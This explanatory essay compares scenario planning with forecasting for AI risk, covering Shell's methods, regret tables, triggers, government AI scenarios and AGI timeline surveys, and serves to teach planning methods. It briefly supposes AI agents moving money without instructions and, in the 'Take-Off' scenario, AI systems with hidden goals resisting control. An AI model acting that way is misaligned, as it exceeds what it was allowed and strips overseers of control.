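# Scenario planning versus prediction for uncertain technological risks

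## What is the difference between a scenario and a forecast?

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. People can later check it against events. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Scenario planners test decisions against several scenarios instead of one expected future. Nuclear strategists in the United States began working this way in the 1950s, and large companies followed around 1970. Planners now use the method for climate change, epidemics, terrorism and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

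Readers easily confuse forecasts with scenarios because both describe the future to help people make decisions. The difference matters most for a danger that has never occurred, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

### One risk stated four ways

One possible danger is a cyberattack, run mostly by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), that cuts off electricity to a million people for three days. A writer could present this danger to the public in at least four ways. The figures here are illustrative.

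- A forecast: "There is a 20% chance that this will happen by the end of 2030."
- A conditional projection: "If AI systems keep getting better at hacking at their present rate, and power companies keep spending what they now spend on security, a small criminal group will be able to do this by 2030."
- A scenario: "In the winter of 2029 a criminal group rents several thousand AI agents, which find a flaw in software that many power companies share. The first company to notice keeps quiet for two days, fearing for its share price. By then the agents are inside eleven others."
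- A warning: "Power companies are not ready for an attack of this kind, and they should start practising manual operation now."

A forecast gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a stated date. A single outcome cannot show that a 20% forecast was wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. But if a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty should happen. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen by the stated date and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25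 either way. Forecasts can be scored this way only if they are worded precisely enough for two people to agree on whether the event happened.

Someone who makes a projection claims only that a certain result will follow if a certain condition holds. The projection is wrong if the condition holds and the result does not follow, but if the condition never holds, the projection has not been tested. Readers tend to overlook the condition. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the record of a commission that met to discuss the coming decades, the scientist Roger Revelle recalled that in 1935 American planners had projected that the country's population would be 165 million in 1990. It had already reached 190 million by 1965. The man in charge of the projection had said that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention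 to the rider," Revelle said.

A scenario's author commits mostly to telling a coherent story. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) examined whether specialists agreed on what the word meant. They collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is ...", kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words. The definitions overlapped a good deal. They describe a scenario as a possible and plausible story or description about the future and forces outside its user's control, belonging to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. A critic can therefore fault the blackout story for containing a contradiction, a step that could not happen, or a company behaving as no company would. The critic can also fault the set if every story in it is a variation on the same attack. But a quiet winter in 2029 does not count against the scenario, because its author never said that the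 attack would come.

A warning joins a claim about danger to a recommendation. Its author may give no probability, yet implies one high enough to justify the recommended action. So the author can be wrong about either the danger or the remedy. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who brought the word "scenario" into planning, told the same commission that people who describe the future and get it wrong bear less responsibility than people who recommend a policy. He thought recommendations should first go through at least one or two rounds of deliberate fault-finding. Warnings are also hard to check afterwards. If the power companies practise and no blackout follows, the practice may have prevented one, or the danger may never have existed.

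The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a guide to building and using scenarios in climate policy, ranks most types of statements about the future by confidence. "Forecast" and "prediction" usually imply the most confidence, "projection" implies less, and "scenario" implies still less, with more conditions attached. Usage varies, though, and some practitioners reject a sharp distinction between scenarios and forecasts. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, would count scenarios as forecasts in a broad sense, since every statement about the future rests on assumptions and expectations.

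### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A forecast of 20% doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at the number. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities, either from the structure of the thing (a fair die) or from a long record (house fires, for an insurer), and "uncertainty" for cases where they have no such basis for a number. Economists now often call the second Knightian uncertainty.

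Royal Dutch/Shell's experience shows how different scenarios and forecasts feel to the people making decisions. In *Scenarios*, an article about his years as a planner there, Pierre Wack (1985) described managers who routinely and comfortably staked $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry. They had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations, and the option of spreading their bets. But when the planners showed the same managers several possible futures for the world oil market, the managers did not know what to do with them, because their training had not taught them how to structure those uncertainties.

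Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. There may be plenty of estimates, each with an argument behind it, but no accepted way to choose between them. Much of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, fits this description. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, found that some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently. Much of it remains even when they use the same definition. People with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

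### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

The word "scenario" covers several kinds of exercise. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted them by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target.

Predictive scenarios are used to estimate what will happen. An analyst might extend the trend in AI hacking ability to 2030, then vary the assumptions to see how much the result changes. Such a scenario is hard to distinguish from a projection, and Börjeson and colleagues conceded that Kahn would have refused to call it a scenario. They kept the label because many practitioners use it.

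Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. Their writers need only believe that each scenario is likely enough to be worth a busy person's time. Users often learn something about the present from them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes a 1960s crisis exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran. One participant realised that local stocks of fuel for American jets were ten times larger than planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene, which jets can burn. This finding was equally true and useful whether or not the Soviet Union invaded.

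In a normative scenario, planners describe a future they recommend, rather than one they expect, and ask how to get there. They might begin with a 2035 in which no cyberattack can black out a city for more than an hour, then work backwards to the laws, spare parts and training that would have to come first. Planners call this backcasting. They can also start with a bad future and ask what would have to be true for people to avoid it. A French school of scenario work, *la prospective*, developed around preferred futures.

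Most real scenarios mix these purposes to some degree. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program advises writers to distinguish the parts of a story included because they seem likely from those included because someone wants or fears them. Its guide calls it a fundamental error to read an illustrative story as a confident prediction. AI 2027, a detailed 2025 story about the arrival of superhuman AI, shows how difficult it is to maintain this distinction in public.

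### Kahn, Wack and the single best guess

Kahn began writing hypothetical wars at RAND in the 1950s, when it was advising the US Air Force. RAND's exercises had grown out of military war games, and its analysts wanted short sketches of a crisis for players to respond to. The word "scenario" came from Hollywood, which had replaced it with "screenplay". According to one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Kahn because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn apparently liked the word because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. He used these stories to show the Air Force that a confrontation with the Soviet Union could end in very different ways depending on the sequence of events, and that some outcomes were much better than others.

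In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank where he applied the scenario method to whole societies. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, answered the complaint that scenarios might be divorced from reality by saying that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". He refused to consider only the most probable case, arguing that many past events seem plausible to us only because they occurred and that a person who knew no history might not believe any of them. A planner who considers only what seems probable today will therefore leave out much of what is coming.

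Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener built a baseline they called a "surprise-free" projection, which seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility, and then described variations on it. But even the least surprising story can be unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

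Wack also came to refuse to forecast, through his work in business. In 1965 Shell had introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, not quite intentionally, assumed that conditions would stay much the same. Longer-range studies in the following years suggested that the oil market was about to shift in favour of the producing countries, with sharp changes in price. If that was right, the forecasts used in the planning system were probably wrong. Shell tried scenarios as an alternative in 1971. Wack usually gets the credit, but others at the company brought him in, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), he and his colleague Ted Newland shaped the practice together.

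Wack wrote that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, "and that is what makes them so dangerous", because managers come to rely on them and they then fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs them. He cited the summer of 1981, when the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. He thought better forecasters would not solve this problem, because no one could deduce a single right projection from past behaviour.

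Wack thought parts of the future were knowable. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can say the flood will reach Rishikesh in about two days and Benares several days after that. By 1973 Wack and his colleagues at Shell regarded a steep rise in oil prices as settled in the same way, but they admitted they did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go. So they had managers work through scenarios in which an oil shock came before, during or after a recession. Whether this made Shell better at its business is disputed.

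Both men also declined to put probabilities on their scenarios. According to Millett, Wack thought numbers would make the stories look like the statistical forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric did attach rough probabilities to its scenarios in the same period, but Wilson later dropped them and adopted Wack's approach. Specialists still share this attitude. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to manage "without trying to predict the future".

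### Preparing without agreed odds

Wack compared accidents in the oil business to typhoons in the Philippines. The weather there is usually mild, but builders make roofs strong anyway because only the timing of the next storm is uncertain. Similarly, planners who use a preparedness framing get ready for a risk without first settling when or whether it will occur.

Military planners work out how they would respond to a war over Taiwan, or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even while they disagree about how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues say that planners choose contingencies that are plausible, would have grave consequences and require preparation. They want governments to treat AGI the same way, asking "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of "when will AGI arrive?" They add that a bare probability is of limited use to officials, because knowing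 that an event has a 20% chance does little to help them judge whether a given policy would make it 10% or 30%.

Shell ran an exercise of this kind in 1985, when oil stood at $28 a barrel and was rising. According to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, the planners asked senior managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16, which oil people considered catastrophic. The managers had to say what their governments, their competitors and they themselves would do, without debating whether the price would actually fall.

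Part of the appeal of scenarios is that they give people more time to prepare. *Foresight for AGI Safety Strategy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had worked both in government and on technical AI safety, describes a hypothetical minister who gives officials three months to write a policy on AI image generation. That is probably too short to write a good one, but officials who had thought the possibility through four years earlier would already have a draft.

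The simplest objection is that governments have limited staff, money and attention, and people can think up serious, plausible contingencies much faster than any government can prepare for them. Planners therefore have to rank them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program accepts that any scenario used for serious planning presumes "some minimal threshold of likelihood" that justifies studying it. In a comment on the forum post, its author agreed that planners must still prioritise by plausibility. A defence ministry that prepares for a war over Taiwan but not for one over Portugal has made a judgement about the odds, even if nobody has written down a number.

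## How do planners use scenarios to decide what to do?

The best-known method of scenario planning grew out of the work at Shell. Planners start with a decision someone has to make, use two axes to create four possible futures, and test the decision in each.

As an example, imagine a mid-sized country with no leading AI company of its own. Its government has to decide this year what to do about serious harm from AI between now and 2030. It has three options:

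- Wait, and rely on existing laws.
- Build response capacity: hire people who can test AI systems, open a line for reporting incidents, and rehearse what each ministry would do in an emergency.
- Impose strict limits now, by keeping advanced AI agents out of hospitals, banks and power companies until they have passed a licensing test.

### The two-axis method

Officials first state the decision narrowly enough to test. For example, they might ask which of three options should go into this year's budget, because "How should we prepare for AI?" is too broad.

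Next, planners list the forces that could change the result, such as the pace of AI progress, the price of computing, public trust and relations between the United States and China. Some things are nearly certain, such as the fact that nobody can recall AI models people have already downloaded. Planners include these in every scenario, as Wack did with the rise in oil prices. They leave out the government's own choices, because those are what they want to test. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios written for British officials, therefore assumes that the UK government does not intervene.

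Officials then rank the remaining forces by how much each would affect the decision and how uncertain it is, and keep the top two. They might choose the pace of AI progress and whether defences keep up with attacks and malfunctions. The two should be able to vary separately. If officials chose "how capable AI is" and "how many tasks AI can do", two of the four combinations of high and low would make no sense.

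| | Defences keep up | Defences fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | AI becomes an ordinary office tool. Incidents are small, and companies fix them. | Criminals use free, downloadable models against hospitals and town councils. No attack is a national emergency, but there is one most weeks. |
| **Fast progress** | AI agents do most office work, and ministries come to depend on them. Companies catch most failures early. | Agents inside the national payment network start moving money without instructions. Ministers have two days to decide whether to shut the network down. |

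Writers expand each box into a story that explains how the world got there. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, derives four futures for employment in 2030 from advances in AI and trends in talent. Having several stories gives planners some protection against anchoring, in which a first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones. Anchoring is more likely when they plan from a single scenario, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020).

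Officials now consider each option in each future, asking what they would be doing and what they would wish they had done earlier. If the payment network fails, ministers need people who can tell them within hours whether the agents are malfunctioning or under attack. A government that waited does not have these people, and hiring them takes a year. Strict limits might have kept the agents out of the network, but would do little about weekly attacks on town councils, because criminals ignore licences and already have the models. Response capacity helps in every future except the quietest.

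Testing options against scenarios often changes the options too. Officials might notice that their new experts could do nothing without records held by a foreign AI company, and revise the plan to include an agreement on access to those records.

### Costs and regret

Officials can go further if they are willing to put a rough cost on each combination. The costs in the table below are invented. They are in billions and include public spending, damage, and the forgone benefits of AI. To keep the arithmetic short, the table omits the future with slow progress and weak defences. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the option costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

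| Option | Slow progress | Fast progress | Fast progress with a serious incident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (8) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Build response capacity | 10 (10) | 12 (0) | 40 (10) | 10 |
| Strict limits now | 40 (40) | 35 (23) | 30 (0) | 40 |

If progress is slow, waiting costs nothing and strict limits cost 40, so a government that imposed strict limits has a regret of 40. If there is a serious incident, strict limits cost 30, the least of any option, while waiting costs 100, so a government that waited has a regret of 70.

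The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is response capacity, whose largest regret is 10. A government that compared only worst-case costs could not choose between capacity and strict limits, since both cost 40 at worst. But capacity costs 40 only after a serious incident, when the best option still costs 30, while strict limits cost 40 when progress is slow and the best option costs nothing.

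Response capacity is the cheapest option in one of the three futures and close to the cheapest in the other two. This makes it a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios. The officials did not have to agree on how likely each future was, but their answer still depends on which futures they listed. Other methods do use rough probabilities.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that real governments make similar investments in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a quite different technology. They also point out that a table like this one is hard to fill in, because regulation prevents some research and nobody can count the research that was never pursued.

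### Triggers

A government that builds capacity this year may still need strict limits later. Planners therefore choose triggers in advance, which are observable events that set off a planned action or a review of the plan. To find them, officials consider the scenarios they most want to avoid and ask what they would see first in each. For example, if government testers find that an AI agent can break into a typical bank's network without human help, the plan might require ministers to decide within 30 days whether to introduce licensing.

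Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is a long way off. One is AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers need more precise wording before anyone could use them. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with early signs that it could reach weeks. A trigger set at "several weeks" would be met much sooner if officials required models to succeed half the time than if they required success nearly every time. The share of AI research done by AI is hard for a government to observe. AI companies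 are best placed to measure it, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and fear of regulation to make them reluctant to share the figure. A government that wants to use this trigger has to arrange access to the data first.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI systems can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for visible changes in jobs and wages before helping workers, provided they have already built the means of delivering that help, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

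They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. But if no response is automatic, officials may explain away every trigger. The 30-day deadline in the example is a compromise because it requires ministers to decide without fixing in advance what they must decide.

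### How governments have written AI scenarios

The UK and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have each published a set of AI scenarios for 2030. The two sets differ in what they vary.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios that differ only in the pace of AI progress. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help. If it slows, they can handle clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own. The paper scores AI's abilities in each scenario from 1 to 5, in areas from language to robotics. It also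 includes variations, such as one in which AI has advanced a long way but only in digital work.

The Government Office for Science wanted scenarios that described more of the world. For its first set, developed in 2023, it consulted over 70 experts and chose five uncertainties. Each had two extremes, so there were 32 combinations. Analysts checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or contradictory, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

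The 2026 update has six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It again has five scenarios:

- *Slow Burn*: progress slows, security measures contain most harms, and AI changes the economy less than people expected.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows to the same degree, but freely available models come close to the best ones and attackers generally outpace defenders.
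- *Augmented Growth*: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy*: AI is about as capable as in *Augmented Growth*, but companies use it to replace large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, countries race each other, and AI systems have hidden goals that lead them to resist control.

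*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* are most useful as a pair. Suppose a ministry wants to regulate AI by licensing a handful of large companies. That could work in *Slow Burn* and would probably fail in *Open Frontier*, although AI is equally capable in both. Officials could not learn this from the OECD's four scenarios alone, because those describe what AI can do and leave the reader to work out its effects on society. But the OECD's approach lets a ministry of health and a ministry of defence start from the same description of AI, and each can then work out the consequences for its own area.

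The sets also disagree about the slowest future worth planning for. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, thought progress might stop at about the level AI had reached by then. AI systems have since moved well beyond that level, so anyone using their set now needs a new lowest case. The Government Office for Science's set does not include a plateau. Even its lowest score for capability means systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

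Neither body gives probabilities, but the British document does contain forecasts. It says that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030, and readers can check both claims against what happens. It also generally assumes that organisations will adopt AI more widely as it becomes more capable, though it acknowledges that very capable AI might spread slowly because of legal and cultural barriers. None of the five scenarios describes that future, so a department whose policy depends on it would have to write its own scenario.

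### The problem of too many futures

Planners can easily think of more than six important uncertainties about AI. Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on existential risk from AI, ran into this problem in February 2024, when it proposed scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. It defined a scenario as a combination of values for several "strategic parameters", such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. In April, the think tank's *AI Clarity* set out a research programme to map the possible scenarios and then see how different strategies perform in them.

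The researchers would judge strategies against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how people could prevent one. A theory of victory should ideally keep reducing the danger over time, because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

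A person can think through the nine scenarios that come from two parameters with three values each. But ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios. At one minute per scenario, testing a single strategy against all of them would take a person more than 18 years of nonstop work.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the number, and each loses something.

Planners can study one parameter at a time. Convergence Analysis describes a paper on European competition law in which Hua and Belfield did this instead of examining all 486 combinations of parameters. The drawback is that this method can miss how parameters interact. For example, most people worried about AI would prefer it to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, because that leaves more time to make it safe. But if making it safe turned out to be easy, they might prefer 5, because the benefits would come sooner.

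Planners can rule out pairs of values that do not fit together, as the British analysts did. Ten parameters with five values each make 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those has 25 pairs of values. An expert therefore has to judge 1,125 pairs of values instead of nearly ten million scenarios. Ruling out one pair on its own removes 390,625 scenarios from further consideration, even if the expert's judgement is mistaken.

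Planners can ask experts which value they expect each parameter to take, then keep the combinations that cluster together. Kilian and colleagues used this method to reduce 15,116,544 combinations of values for 14 parameters to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis objected that scenarios chosen this way are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. It had turned to scenarios because such forecasts are unreliable.

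The last way is to narrow the question. A planner who considers one organisation, one law or only the next five years can drop many parameters. Convergence Analysis mostly took this approach. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports that 25 experts worked through three scenarios at its conference on the economics of AI. A later analysis compared three global strategies (cooperative development, strategic advantage and a moratorium) while varying when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

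### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test a plan against possible futures. Planners using this method start with the plan and derive the scenarios from the results, whereas planners using two axes write the scenarios before they test the plan.

Analysts begin with a proposed plan and a computer model that calculates how the plan performs under any set of assumptions. They run the model thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions, chosen to cover the range of possibilities rather than for their likelihood. They mark every run in which the plan misses its target, then use a statistical search to find a simple description of what those runs have in common.

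Suppose the government in the example tests its plan for response capacity in 10,000 runs, and the plan fails in 1,200. The search finds that 1,000 of these failures occur when there are more than three serious incidents a month and the government takes over a year to hire technical staff. Both conditions are met in 1,250 runs. So the description covers 83% of the failures (1,000 of 1,200), and the plan fails in 80% of the runs that fit it (1,000 of 1,250).

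Those two conditions make up a scenario that matters for this plan. Officials can try to fix the weakness, perhaps by keeping a reserve of outside specialists on contract, and run the model again. They still have to judge whether frequent incidents combined with slow hiring are likely enough to justify paying for the reserve, but this question is much narrower and doesn't require them to agree on when AGI will arrive.

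Lempert and his colleague David Groves used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly when, at the same time, the climate became drier, water imports shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. A computer can search only the factors that someone has put into the model. Water planners had good models of rainfall, demand and supply, but no comparable model exists for the effects of advanced AI on a society. The method is therefore easier to apply to a limited question about AI, such as how many specialists an incident team needs, than to a whole national strategy.

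### Scenario scrutiny

Planners can also test a policy by writing out in detail how it would succeed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls this scenario scrutiny. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing AGI stop looking workable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government and company in the story is acting in its own best interest. If one of them could gain by acting differently, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

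Writing a scenario can show what a proposal leaves out. If the proposal is that the United States should beat China to AGI, the writer has to say what the United States does the day after it wins, while China is perhaps a year behind and trying to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology or do nothing, and each choice leads to a different story. Other proposals turn out to have no content beyond an attractive phrase, and some deal with the wrong part of the problem. The group's example is a law making AI companies liable for harm, which might prevent some careless releases but would not settle what a company should do when it suspects its most powerful system is working against it and a rival is two months behind.

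The group found a flaw in its own plan by writing it out as a story. The plan was for the United States and China to agree to pause development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The group's members realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed what they recommended governments do now.

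That story became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict that the effects in the story would follow if they did. *AI 2040* is therefore a normative scenario that contains a conditional projection, and a critic can reject either part.

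Readers soon found things that the story had not tested. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the story never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although the public dislikes them and the legal powers exist. The same reader doubted that politicians would see AI and relations with China as a single problem by 2028. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader argued that someone might find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that public research would then spread it everywhere. One of the authors replied that restricting what researchers may publish would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The authors also acknowledged that a stricter alternative, which they call Plan S, might be better than their own plan. A follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, called for more scenarios that vary the plan's assumptions,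 and said that team members had different intuitions about secret AI projects.

These gaps come partly from the method. The same people write the policy and the world it operates in, so they can unknowingly leave out whatever would defeat the policy. They may also assume that leaders are more sensible than they are. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that real leaders act on impulse and pride, so a story in which everyone follows their interests can mislead. An author replied that checking a plan against each party's interests is still useful, because a plan is weaker if it works only when a major power acts against its own interests, though this doesn't always rule the plan out. Another commenter thought such stories often leave out who has authority. If a plan needs someone to order a pause, the writers should specify who can order it and who could overrule them.

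The AI Futures Project regards a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. But the story follows only one path, and the policy might fail on all the others. Scenario planning can help by testing the policy against different futures. *Plan A*, for example, depends on an agreement led by two governments. It could be tested against the British scenario *Open Frontier*, in which companies in many countries already compete at the frontier and free models are nearly as good as the best. *Plan A* would then have to explain how two governments could slow down everyone else.

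## How well can the course of AI be predicted?

The government in the example could choose between its three options without knowing when AGI would arrive, which matters most if nobody can predict the date reliably. Some predictions about AI can now be checked. Forecasters do fairly well over a year or two, though they have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive.

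### Estimates of when AGI will arrive

Sarma and colleagues compared the main ways of estimating when advanced AI will arrive and found answers decades apart. Users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, gave a median of about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and when someone could afford it, which gave a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into similar models get dates around 2030. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI would perform like a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years.

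Some forecasts of AI differ because they predict different events. An AI system might first exist inside the company that built it, then come into wide use, and only later change the economy measurably. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole industries. Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these events and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right. The forecasting site Metaculus has to use concrete tests in its questions so that someone can settle them. Such tests are usually easier to pass than a broader standard of general intelligence, which probably makes the site's dates earlier.

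Forecast dates for AGI also move back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters, who mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. AI 2027's lead author moved his from about 2027 to about 2030, and his group's dates then moved slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An official who tied a ten-year programme to such dates in 2023 would have had reason to speed it up, slow it down and speed it up again within three years.

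### How the question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined answers of 774 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

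An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain why researchers' forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Another is that only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

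The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing every task. The other half gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. To get a single date, they also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement.

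A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year. But researchers had given dates near the middle of the century long before ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median between 2040 and 2050, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed researchers in 2019, reported 2060. These surveys used different definitions and reached different people, so they cannot show a precise trend. They suggest that researchers' expected dates moved later and then back, while the Metaculus date moved much closer.

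The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most recent large set of dates that experts predict for AI developments. The institute runs a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

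In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI system on sale to the public that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

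The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, rather than 50%. Panel members were also predicting when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after the system itself appeared.

### Why nobody can say which date is best

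AGI has not arrived, so no one can score forecasts of its arrival. In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, although the data are limited. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, and superforecasters lack technical knowledge of AI. There is no evidence yet on whether forecasting practice or technical knowledge matters more for predicting AGI.

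Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by robustness instead of choosing a date. They rate trends in computing power, the amount companies are investing, and the general movement towards earlier dates as the most robust. They give a middle rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They rank specific dates and forecasts of economic effects last.

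These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, but a signal can be both and still be weak evidence about AGI. Computing power shows what resources developers have, but nobody knows how much AGI would require. The high rating for investment is odd because many of the companies that spend the most also make the boldest predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

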